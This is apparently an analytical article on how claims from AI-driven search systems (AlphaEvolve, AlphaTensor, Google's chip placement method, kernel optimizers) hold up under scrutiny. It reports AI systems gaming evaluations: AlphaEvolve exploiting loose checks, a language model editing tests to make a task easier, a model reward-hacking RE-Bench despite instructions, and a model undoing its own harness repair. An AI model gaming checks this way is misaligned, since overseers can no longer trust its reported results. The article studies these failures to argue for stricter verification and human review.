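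The paper's abstract calls this "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". Critics objected that Shmuel Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications decades ago, and that Abraham Waksman later published a similar one. Winograd's method rewrites the product of a row x and a column y:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) + (x₃ + y₄)(x₄ + y₃) − x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ − y₁y₂ − y₃y₄

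The first two products on the right are different for each of the 16 entries of the result, which makes 32 multiplications. The products of x-values depend only on the row, so the four rows need eight multiplications. The products of y-values depend only on the column, so the four columns need another eight, for a total of 48.

Winograd's method requires entries that commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in either order. Multiplying out the first bracket gives y₂x₂, but the correct result contains x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually different for matrices. Winograd's method therefore fails when the entries are blocks, so it can't be applied recursively and doesn't lower the exponent. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's always keep the entries of the first matrix on the left.

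The reply is right about recursion, which is the main reason to care about the number of multiplications. But complex numbers commute, so Winograd's method also multiplies two complex 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The abstract's claim needs the unstated condition that the method must work even when the entries don't commute. DeepMind knew about the distinction, because Fawzi and colleagues explain it in a footnote to their 2022 supplement. Even with the condition, AlphaEvolve may not have been first, since Dumas and colleagues note that a similar result had been announced before.

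The scheme was also awkward for ordinary use because some of its coefficients are complex. Multiplying two complex numbers generally takes at least three real multiplications, so applying the scheme directly to real matrices could take up to 144 real multiplications.

By June 2025, Dumas and colleagues had removed the complex numbers. They used the fact that for any invertible matrices U, V and W

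(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

A scheme for AB therefore has many equivalent versions with different coefficients and the same number of multiplications. They found a version whose coefficients are all ordinary fractions. It works wherever division by 2 is possible, including over the real numbers but not in arithmetic modulo 2. This made AlphaEvolve's result much more useful. They could find this version because DeepMind had published the scheme itself, not just the number of multiplications, 48.

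### How much the saved multiplication is worth

Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves 1/49, or 2.0%. With k levels of recursion, the saving is 1 − (48/49)^k. The table assumes recursion stops at blocks of 2,048 rows, the size in AlphaTensor's main timing experiment.

| Levels | Multiplications saved | Rows in the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 8,192 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 32,768 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 131,072 |
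| 6 | 11.6% | 8.4 million |

A matrix with 8.4 million rows and columns would fill about 141 terabytes even in a 16-bit format, so six levels at this block size are not feasible on a single chip. Smaller blocks allow more levels, but the additions then take more time relative to the multiplications.

The extra additions offset part of the saving. The operation count that Dumas and colleagues give for their basic version implies 315 additions and multiplications by constants per level. Strassen's method applied twice needs 198, counted in blocks of the same size. The new scheme therefore saves one block multiplication but adds 117 other block operations. If only arithmetic is counted, the new scheme is worthwhile once a block has more than about 59 rows, or the full matrix more than about 240.

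Memory traffic greatly raises that threshold. If each extra block operation reads two blocks from memory and writes one, 117 of them move 702m² bytes for m-by-m blocks of 16-bit numbers. The saved multiplication would have taken 2m³ arithmetic operations. At an H100's peak rates, moving the data takes as long as the saved arithmetic when m is about 104,000, or when the full matrix has about 415,000 rows. A matrix that size takes up 344 gigabytes, several times the chip's memory. Code that merges additions would lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot. Dumas and colleagues also give a version that needs fewer additions because it first converts the matrices to a different form, though a similar conversion speeds up Strassen's method too.

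AlphaTensor's timings allow a rough estimate of the speedup from cutting 49 multiplications to 48. Strassen's method cuts 64 multiplications to 49, which could make the code up to 31% faster, but on the TPU it gained only 6.6% for matrices with 8,192 rows, about a fifth of the possible speedup. If the step from 49 to 48 achieved the same fraction of its possible speedup, it would gain less than half a percent.

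Rounding is the remaining problem. Suppose a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1 and b22 = 1,000,000,000. The ordinary method correctly calculates c12 as 1 × 1 + 0 × b22 = 1. Strassen's method first calculates b12 − b22 = −999,999,999, which a 32-bit format rounds to −1,000,000,000. It then adds 1,000,000,000 and returns 0. The algebraic proof doesn't cover this error because it assumes exact arithmetic.

Schemes with the same number of multiplications can differ greatly in accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues report a stability factor of 144 (lower is better) for Strassen's method applied twice, and factors between 136 and 1,046 for AlphaTensor's schemes with 49 multiplications. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a 48-multiplication scheme meant to reduce the error.

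### Google's reported gains in production

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. Novikov and colleagues list four applications: job scheduling in data centres, kernels for training language models, circuit design for Google's AI chips, and the attention operation in language models. Buntz (2025) reports in *Why Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future R&D payoffs* that the scheduling work gave Google's data centres 0.7% more operational capacity.

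The 0.7% gain is probably worth far more than the 48-multiplication scheme. It is like adding 7,000 servers for every million, and it applies to whatever the servers are running.

But outsiders can't check the figure without Google's scheduler, its workload and the method that AlphaEvolve's version replaced. The gain depends on how good that earlier method was, just as a kernel's speedup depends on its baseline. Google has a good reason to measure its own capacity accurately, so the figure may well be right, but it is still a company's report about its own product.

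The mathematical results are much more open, because DeepMind published them in a notebook that anyone can run. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and report that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

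### Loopholes in approximate checks

Many mathematical searches have a simple, exact evaluation program. If the goal is a large graph with a certain property, the program checks the property and counts the vertices or edges. Other problems impose a condition at infinitely many points, and a program that only samples those points can accept a wrong answer.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The team also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the setup instead of solving the problem. Some evaluation programs checked a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at discrete points. Others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language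 models.

Checking a function only at separate points can miss negative values between them. For example, cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number, so a program that tests x = 0, 1, 2 and so on would classify it as positive, even though it equals −1 halfway between those points. Testing at every tenth would catch this function but not cos(20πx). A search rewarded for negative values will tend to find functions that dip below zero between the tested points, wherever those points are.

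A limit on the function's slope would make it possible to rule out negative values between the tested points. If the slope never exceeds L and the tested points are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest tested point. Requiring a value of at least Lh/2 at every tested point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. For cos(2πx) tested at whole numbers, the required value is about 3.14, but the function equals 1 at those points, so it fails the test.

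*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark of open-ended mathematical problems with deterministic verifiers, which always give the same verdict on the same candidate. This makes results repeatable but doesn't guarantee that the check is exact. For example, a test of whether a function always equals 1 that only checks whole numbers is deterministic, but it would wrongly accept cos(2πx) every time.

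One of the 67 problems shows how a known limit can expose some errors. It asks for a function f, never negative, that makes the following ratio as small as possible:

largest value of (f ∗ f)(t) ÷ (total area under f)²

Here f ∗ f is the function's convolution with itself, which sums f(t − x) × f(x) over all x. The area is measured between −1/4 and 1/4. A function that is constant on that interval and zero elsewhere gives a ratio of 2. Before the AlphaEvolve work, the best known function gave 1.50992, and mathematicians had proved that no function can give a ratio below 1.28.

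An evaluation program that looks for the largest value at too few points may miss the peak and report a ratio that is too low. For the constant function, checking only t = 1/4 gives 1 instead of 2. That error is detectable because 1 is below the proven lower limit of 1.28, just as a kernel timing can be rejected if it is faster than the hardware allows. A false ratio of 1.4 would pass this check and look like a breakthrough.

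This check can be made exact. If f consists of steps of equal width, f ∗ f is linear between evenly spaced points, so its largest value occurs at one of those points, and the program has only a finite number of them to test.

A score that guides the search well may not be suitable for certifying the result. In a problem about cylinders that all have to touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues got better results by scoring the distances between cylinders than they would have by counting contacts, because distances show whether the search is getting closer. But two cylinders separated by a billionth of a millimetre don't touch, and a nearly perfect score doesn't prove that an exact solution exists, so such a search needs a separate final check.

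### From a good score to a proof

Georgiev and colleagues went beyond numerical scores in their work on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. They looked for sets with as few points as possible in a grid where arithmetic is modulo a prime number. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such sets, and the evaluation program scored them by their average size over many primes. A construction that works for all the tested primes could still fail for an untested one.

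The researchers therefore gave promising constructions to Deep Think, another Google AI system, and asked it for a formula for the size and a proof. They compared the formula with the sizes they had already computed. For one three-dimensional construction, AlphaProof, a third system, turned the proof into code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The new three-dimensional sets included one with

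p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. With p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The improvement over earlier work is slight, since the first two terms were already known.

The researchers couldn't complete this chain of checks in four dimensions. The proof involved more advanced mathematics than AlphaProof could handle, and Deep Think gave only an approximate formula, which they couldn't compare with the computed sizes. They checked the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand.

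For other work with AlphaEvolve, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* likewise states that a mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it.

People also influence which results the search finds. For a type of set related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve at first missed the best known size. When the researchers told it what size was possible, it quickly improved and eventually matched that size. They report that setting up a problem took a few hours on average and did not require extensive expert supervision.

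*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes a more laborious process, in which experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible if writing a first evaluation program takes hours and learning what it fails to rule out takes much longer. Georgiev and colleagues likewise say that they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, and that it always did much better when used by an expert on the problem.

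They announced a public repository with code for some of their experiments, and *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, cites a version from July 2026. Anyone who suspects that a check is too loose can therefore write a stricter one and run it on the published constructions, which nobody outside Google can do for the data-centre scheduler.

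## Google's chip placement method and the dispute over its baselines

Outsiders can only partly check Google's chip placement method because the company has released code but not the chip designs behind its main claim. Critics have therefore tested the method on other designs. Five years after the claim appeared, Google and its critics still disagree about whether the method beats older ones.

### Arranging memory blocks on a chip

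Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are small ones such as logic gates. Macro placement means choosing where the macros go. A good placement keeps the wires short, gets signals to their destinations on time and leaves enough room for the wiring. Commercial software takes up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement, so a search that has to evaluate tens of thousands of placements needs a faster way to score them.

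Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that places macros on a grid one at a time, largest first. A simpler program then places the standard cells in clusters, and the harness calculates a proxy cost:

proxy cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

The method estimates the wire length for each group of connected components as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them. Components at (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 6) need a rectangle 3 units wide and 4 high, so their estimated wire length is 7. Congestion estimates how full the most crowded wiring areas are, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The user sets the weights λ and γ. The formula does not include timing or power.

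The network gets no reward until it has placed the last macro. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes the method for needing many trial layouts to learn.

### The 2021 claim

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that their method takes under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They pre-trained the network on 20 blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU, then fine-tuned it on five others and compared the results with three baselines.

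The first baseline was the set of layouts that Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. The new layouts had a shorter worst delay on all five blocks. Their wires were shorter on three blocks and about 0.3% longer on the other two. But the total delay, summed over all late signals, was worse on three blocks. On one of them it was 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the engineers' layout. Calling these totals "comparable" is generous, although Mirhoseini and colleagues say that both sets of layouts met the timing requirements.

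The second baseline was RePlAce, an academic placement program. On three blocks, its layouts had wires 4% to 13% shorter than Google's, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged three of its five layouts unusable because of late signals or congestion. They had run RePlAce without its option for optimizing timing. This is defensible because their own method doesn't optimize timing either, but it leaves open how well RePlAce could have done with it.

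The third baseline was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, plus some early ones that make it worse. After 18 hours, its layouts had 14.4% longer wires and 24.1% more congestion than Google's had after six hours. Both figures are proxy estimates, and the paper gives no final timing or power for the annealed layouts.

The six hours also exclude pre-training, which took 48 hours on 20 machines. Mirhoseini and colleagues count one GPU as ten ordinary processors, which gives 1,920 processor-hours for their method and 2,880 for annealing. By the same rule, pre-training adds 19,200 processor-hours. A company that designs many chips can spread that computation over all of them, but for a single chip the full amount counts.

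### The critics and the interests on both sides

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method whose source code Google had not released. They found that simulated annealing and commercial software produced better layouts. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined their results with an unpublished internal Google study and reached the same conclusion. *Communications of the ACM* published a later version of Markov's paper in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

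Google's side replied that month. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, stand by the original claim and reject both critiques.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean all have Google affiliations, and the 2021 paper lists one patent and one patent application on the method. Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce, one of the programs Google says its method beat. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that his article did not disclose that he had co-written the unpublished Google study. They also say a Google committee refused to publish that study because the data did not support the conclusions.

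### Google's objections and the second test

Goldie and colleagues object that Cheng's team skipped pre-training, which removed the method's main advantage. They add that the team used 26 programs to generate practice layouts instead of 512, used eight GPUs instead of 16, and stopped training too early on all four designs with published training curves. They also object that the team's test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's used technology below 7 nanometres.

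Cheng and colleagues skipped pre-training because Google's code came without scripts for it and, according to Google's notes, training from scratch gave comparable or better results on its public example. But the objections warranted new experiments, and the team ran them for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

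This time they started from a pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024. They used 256 programs to generate layouts, doubled the recommended amount of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept to eight GPUs because an earlier paper by Google researchers had recommended that setup. On Google's public example, a processor called Ariane, their runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787, so it is hard to argue that they ran the method badly.

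Pre-training shortened the wires on BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, by 31% at 45 nanometres and by 22% at 7 nanometres. On an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, training failed without it. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that leaving pre-training out of the 2023 test mattered.

It didn't change the overall ranking, though. Annealing still produced shorter wires on BlackParrot, by 13% and 18%. Across nine cases, covering three designs in each of three technologies, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six and shorter wires than the pre-trained model in seven. Google's method had the lowest proxy cost in the other three, all on the largest design, MemPool Group. By the team's count, the pre-trained model beat annealing on total delay in six cases.

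It was also much cheaper. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, the pre-trained model used 21,507 processor-hours and annealing 896.

The stronger annealing program may explain part of the reversal since 2021. It allows more kinds of changes than Google's version did, runs 80 searches at once, and stops them nine times to replace the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. On the Ariane with 532 macros, its wires were 12% shorter than those from Google's pre-trained model, and it took 10 hours instead of 189. Mirhoseini and colleagues had argued that annealing can't cope with large modern designs.

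For small designs, the new runs fit the six-hour claim. The pre-trained model took 36 hours on Ariane, but that run used twice the recommended training and hardware that Cheng and colleagues estimate to be 2.6 times slower than Google's. Correcting for both gives about seven hours. By the same calculation, MemPool Group would take 17 to 22 hours.

Goldie and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare their method with closed commercial software released years later. Cheng and colleagues responded by running a 2019 version of the placement software from Cadence, a large maker of chip design tools. On Ariane at 7 nanometres, the software's layout had 13% shorter wires than that of Google's pre-trained model, but its total delay was worse.

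### Whether a lower proxy cost means a better chip

To judge the final quality, Cheng and colleagues put each macro placement through Cadence's software, which placed the standard cells and routed all the wires. These are the results for MemPool Group at 7 nanometres (lower is better in every column):

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Power | Total delay | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method | 1.063 | 27.2 m | 1,402 mW | 629 ns | 113 |
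| Simulated annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 m | 1,402 mW | 941 ns | 10 |
| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 m | 1,387 mW | 820 ns | 0.6 |
| Cadence | 1.541 | 23.3 m | 1,343 mW | 225 ns | 1.1 |
| Human experts | 1.614 | 24.6 m | 1,354 mW | 193 ns | Under 12 |

Google's method has the best proxy cost and the longest wires. The human layout has the worst proxy cost and the smallest total delay.

The weights partly explain this. Cheng and colleagues set λ and γ to 0.5, following advice from Google engineers on density, so wire length contributes only 0.072 of the 1.063 proxy cost. Nearly all the rest comes from density and congestion. The human layout scores badly on both, but the problems it was penalized for mostly didn't occur, and after routing it had about as many violations of the wiring rules as Google's.

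Comparing methods could be misleading if each has its own typical style of layout, so Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 layouts that Google's method had produced for Ariane at 7 nanometres. They report Kendall's rank correlation, τ. If there are no ties, two rankings agree on the order of a share (1 + τ) ÷ 2 of the pairs of layouts, so τ is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.

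| Final measurement | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total delay | 0.090 | 55% |
| Worst delay | 0.051 | 53% |

Choosing the layout with the lower proxy cost is therefore a moderately good way to get shorter wires, but it is barely better than chance for improving timing.

Goldie and colleagues had already objected to a similar table in the 2023 paper. That table covered a single 45-nanometre design and only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of the paper's results. The new table uses a 7-nanometre design but has a similar cutoff of 1.0. Cutoffs tend to lower correlations, and the proxy cost may well separate terrible layouts from decent ones. But the search eventually has to choose among the decent ones, so the correlation in that range matters most.

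They also argue that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, and cite a study of another placement program in which similar proxies did track the final measurements. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Goldie and Mirhoseini co-wrote, likewise reports that shortcuts in calculating the score, such as clustering the standard cells and using a grid, do not significantly harm the feedback. Even an exact calculation of wire length, congestion and density would leave out timing.

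Timing is also the noisiest of the final measurements. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's method from scratch nine times on Ariane and got total delays between 60 and 355 nanoseconds, while wire length varied by only a few percent. Mirhoseini and colleagues tested how much their results varied between runs, but reported only the proxy costs from those tests. Much of their timing improvement on five blocks could therefore be due to chance.

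### Initial placements from commercial software

Before Google's method starts, commercial software converts the design into a list of connected components and gives each standard cell a rough position. Google used these positions to even out the clusters of standard cells. Critics suspected that Google's method received part of the commercial software's solution through these clusters.

In 2023 Cheng and colleagues tested whether the initial cell positions helped Google's method. They gave every cell the same position, for instance in a corner of the chip. Wires were up to 10% shorter with the original positions, which seemed to confirm that they helped. Goldie and colleagues replied that stacking all the cells on one point had produced useless clusters. They ran their own test on a TPU block without using any initial positions, and the wire length was 5,133, compared with 5,176 when the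 positions were used.

The second assessment supports Google on this point. With the newer code, longer training and a 7-nanometre Ariane, the layout that used the initial positions had the longest wires of the five versions tested. Leaving the positions out made the wires 5% shorter. This objection no longer has much support, although each test covered only one design.

### Evidence that only Google can check

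The comparison with human engineers depends on data that Google has not published. Markov points out that the 2021 paper omits the number, sizes and shapes of the macros in each block, and doesn't describe the engineers' experience or effort. On the two larger public designs, Cheng and colleagues found that human layouts beat Google's pre-trained model in five of six cases. The experts, from IBM, ETH Zurich and their own university, spent less than 12 hours on each design. Google's engineers may have been worse at placing macros than these experts, or the method may do better on TPU blocks, which resemble its training data.

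Google has better evidence than the published table, from a blind study it ran on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by final quality without knowing where they came from, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Goldie and colleagues say that the vendors' licences prohibit a public comparison. The study is much better designed than a comparison of proxy costs, and its result contradicts the tests on public chips. Outsiders can't find out why, because they don't have the blocks or the software settings.

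Google has also used the method in products. Goldie and colleagues count 10 layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, plus seven in Axion, a data-centre processor. Markov suggests that Google may be using inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues reply that the TPU is worth far more to Google than a paper. This is convincing, because engineers would be unlikely to put bad layouts into such an important product. But the method's use in products shows only that its layouts are good enough, since a strong annealing program might have produced equally good ones with fewer resources.

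The first production layouts went through simulated annealing after the neural network had finished. The 2021 paper measures the effect of this step, although Markov complains that it doesn't. Annealing shortened the wires by about 1%, so it can't account for the quality of those layouts.

### Nature's investigation and the addendum

In September 2023, the journal Nature added a note to the 2021 paper that critics had questioned its performance claims. It removed the note a year later, after an investigation and a second peer review, and published an addendum by Google's researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote a Nature editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting".

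Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum, the pre-trained model and a new name for the method, AlphaChip. According to Markov, the addendum's new results cover one more unpublished TPU block, and Google did not describe the data used for pre-training. Without that description, readers can't rule out that the pre-training data included some of the public test designs.

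The investigation is evidence against misconduct. A former Google researcher had alleged fraud in court filings after the company fired him, but Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement in which a Google investigator said the researcher had admitted having no evidence. A paper written without misconduct can still use weak baselines, as happened with KernelBench, and neither the investigation nor the lawsuit settles whether this one did.

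### Experiments that could settle the rest

Google could run the public annealing program on its five original blocks and publish only the ratios between the two methods' results. Cheng and colleagues did something similar for their 12-nanometre designs, where they had to protect a manufacturer's secrets. The test would need little computing, since the program runs on a single server in under 12 hours. If annealing did clearly worse on final wire length, power and timing over several runs, the 2021 claim would look much stronger.

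Google could let outsiders test its method by running it on the public 7-nanometre designs, with its own settings and as much computing power as it likes, and publishing the coordinates of the macros. Anyone with a licence for Cadence's software could then evaluate the layouts using the scripts that Cheng and colleagues have released. Nobody would need Google's training data or have to rebuild its code, and disputes about pre-training and convergence would no longer matter.

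## What the cases share and what they show about unsupervised checkers

The chip dispute is the only case in which nobody can yet say how much of the claim is true. In the others, somebody ran the code, read it or did the algebra, and could then tell how much of the claim was correct.

| Claim | What failed | Who found it | Time until then | Check that would have exposed it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
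| Sakana, February 2025: kernels 10–100x faster | Correctness check | An outside user, main_horse | Within two days | Run the candidate before the reference | 1.1x to 2x, by the company's later estimate |
| Sakana's newer system: 3.13x average on KernelBench | Tasks and baselines | METR, then Sakana | Before publication | Vary the inputs and read the task | 1.49x on the other 112 tasks |
| CUDA-L1: 17.7x average | Timer | Its developers and outside testers | Unclear | Wait for every queue, or use an ordinary clock | 3.12x mean, 1.42x median |
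| GenProg: 55 of 105 bugs fixed | Tests | Qi and colleagues | Three years | Compare the program's output | Correct patches for 2 bugs |
| AlphaDev: sorting up to 70% faster | Baseline | Outside programmers | Same year | Time an ordinary sorting network | Correct routines that take 4–6% less time than sorting networks |
| AlphaTensor: new schemes, faster on two chips | Nothing, but a 1969 method gives much of the gain | DeepMind's own timings | At publication | Time the older method too | Proven schemes and a smaller gain |
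| AlphaEvolve: first improvement on Strassen in 56 years | Claim of novelty | Outside critics | Same year | Search the literature | A proven scheme with 48 multiplications |
| Google's chip placement: as good as engineers or better | Disputed: baselines and proxy cost | Cheng's team and Markov | Two years, still open after five | Run strong annealing on Google's own blocks | Undecided |

The eight cases involve different problems. Sakana's first announcement, CUDA-L1 and GenProg included false results. Sakana's 3.13x was probably an accurate measurement, but on tasks where a high speedup often meant little. AlphaDev, AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve produced correct programs and schemes, but critics question their novelty and practical value.

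The flaws took from two days to three years to discover, even though Sakana and GenProg's developers both released what their systems had produced. Publishing results lets others re-examine them, but only if someone is motivated to do so.

### How a search magnifies a rare fault

Suppose a harness wrongly accepts one candidate in 100, and each of these appears to run 50x faster than the baseline, while the best valid candidate for every task reaches 1.5x. A single false acceptance is then enough for an invalid candidate to rank as the fastest for a task, and the chance of at least one among n independent candidates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

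| Candidates per task | Tasks won by a false result | Average speedup reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.0x |
| 10 | 10% | 6.1x |
| 40 | 33% | 17.6x |
| 300 | 95% | 47.6x |

The harness is equally accurate in every row. The row with 40 candidates resembles CUDA-L1, where the timing fault affected 33% of the kernels and the first reported average was 17.7x. The resemblance is partly luck, since the 1% and the 50x are made up, but the row shows how a fault that is rare in any one attempt can largely determine the reported average.

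A harness's error rate on typical candidates is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on winners. To keep false winners below 1% with 40 candidates per task, the harness could wrongly accept only about one candidate in 4,000. Confirming that with 95% confidence would require auditing roughly 12,000 random candidates and finding no errors. Auditing 300 winners and finding no errors would show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of winners are false, so it makes far more sense to audit winners.

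The 33% figure assumes that the fault is equally likely on every task. If the fault can occur on only a tenth of the tasks and affects 10% of the candidates on those tasks, the overall rate is still 1%, but false results can win at most 10% of the tasks. Compromised tasks follow this pattern because the shortcut exists only in tasks where somebody made a mistake.

If a harness only passes or fails candidates, and wrong patches that pass are 99 times as common as correct ones, the first patch GenProg accepts will be wrong 99% of the time, however long the search is.

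### Testing the argument for unsupervised checking

A reasonable argument for letting a program judge these searches alone is that it applies the same standard to every candidate and can test more of them in a day than a person could read in a year. People could accept its result without inspecting the winning candidate if four premises held: the check captures the goal, the candidate can't influence the check, the check's errors are independent of the score, and repairs keep pace with new exploits.

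**The check captures the goal.** This holds best when the goal is narrow. AlphaTensor's algebraic check proves that a scheme multiplies matrices correctly, and AlphaDev's tests cover every order of the input numbers, but neither check measures whether the result is useful. The compromised KernelBench tasks, GenProg's test suites and the proxy cost for chips all miss something the user wanted.

Even a careful task designer can leave a gap. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes an Anthropic hiring test in which engineers had to speed up code for a simulated chip. For a new version, he made a puzzle from one of his own difficult optimizations that involved transposing data. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the difficult part by transposing the whole computation. Hume hadn't thought of this and considers it a great optimization. But it would not have worked on the real problem,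 so he changed the puzzle to rule it out. A harness could not have detected this gap, because the solution was correct.

Research tasks have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes AI agents that worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A strong model trained on correct answers outperforms the weak supervisor, and the agents were scored on the share of that gap they recovered. They recovered 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

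**The candidate can't influence the check.** GenProg and Sakana's system both violated this premise without any information about their harnesses. A model that can edit files can do so more easily. When Anthropic publicly released an earlier version of Hume's test, it asked people to submit programs that needed as few simulated clock cycles as possible. According to a public copy of the test's instructions, every first-day submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier.

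Telling a model not to game a task may not help. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that a model gamed the task when asked to speed up a script that trains another model. The experimenter suspected a misunderstanding and added a sentence to the prompt saying that the model had to train its own model and couldn't just copy the reference, but this made no difference.

This is nevertheless the premise that engineers can do most about, by running the harness where the candidate can't reach it.

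**Some errors raise the score.** The faults that produced the false speedups in the table let a candidate skip work or hide it from the timer, so a search for speed selects them. Other errors are probably independent of the score. A kernel that loses a NaN may take the same time as one that preserves it, so this fault should be about as common among the winners as among other kernels.

Better engineering can make evaluation errors rarer, but it can't easily stop the remaining ones from raising scores. An exact check avoids this problem because it leaves no errors for the search to select.

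Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits emerge even after it patches the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues had one language model attack a harness while another repaired it. The attacker was still finding new exploits in KernelBench when the experiment stopped after 14 rounds, although the attacks reserved for testing had stopped working by round eight. A harness can therefore block a fixed set of attacks and still have other holes.

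A model can also undo its own repair. In round 11, the repairing model found that its harness rejected legitimate kernels and narrowed the rule responsible. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's legitimate kernels that passed rose from 0% to 94%. Over the next two rounds, the model copied the broad rule back in from other tasks, and the share fell back to 0%.

AlphaTensor's claim that its schemes are correct meets all four premises, but its claim that they are faster doesn't, because the second claim depends on a timer and a baseline. The argument for unsupervised checking is therefore sound for statements that a program can prove, but weak for nearly all claims about speed.

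### Better harnesses, human readers and automated attacks

Sakana responded to its own failure by testing kernels under more conditions and adding language models that read the code before it is tested. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* reports that the whole search costs about $5 per kernel in model fees and takes less than two hours on four GPUs, so the added checks are cheap.

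The verifiers' accuracy of 73% to 82% offers less protection than it seems to. If a verifier caught 80% of the false acceptances in the earlier example, one candidate in 500 would still be wrongly accepted. With 40 candidates per task, 8% of tasks would still contain at least one false acceptance. That is much lower than 33%, but it assumes that the verifier recognizes exploits as well as ordinary bugs. Sakana's researchers tuned their verifiers to find ordinary bugs and then tried the prompts on about 20 new kernels, which provides little evidence of how well they catch exploits. The search also rewards any kernel that gets past the verifier and then scores well.

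The Stanford lab puts less trust in automation. It considers designing reward signals that withstand exploitation an open problem, and strongly recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring output, even after all automated checks have run. This suits search well, because people only have to read the winners. If each kernel takes half an hour to read, reading the winners for 250 tasks would take 125 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 40 candidates per task.

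Inspecting only high scores misses false results that show modest speedups. It is also of limited use in reinforcement learning, where thousands of scores change the model before anyone could read the programs that received them.

Human review is fallible too. Sakana's researchers checked their top kernels before the February release but overlooked the memory bug. In the *KernelAudit* study, two reviewers disagreed on almost a quarter of the kernels. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had let through, though this was the company's test of its own product. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of its code.

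A reviewer can also reject something valid. Hume says most people who take his test conclude at some point that memory bandwidth makes further progress impossible. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same conclusion and stopped. After he told it how few cycles were possible, it found one of the tricks that get around the limit. A reviewer who didn't know of such a trick might have called the result physically impossible.

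Zhong and colleagues want to automate both the attack and the repair so that people don't have to find each exploit by hand. Repairs can also spread between tasks that share a harness. The final harness for their matrix multiplication task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself.

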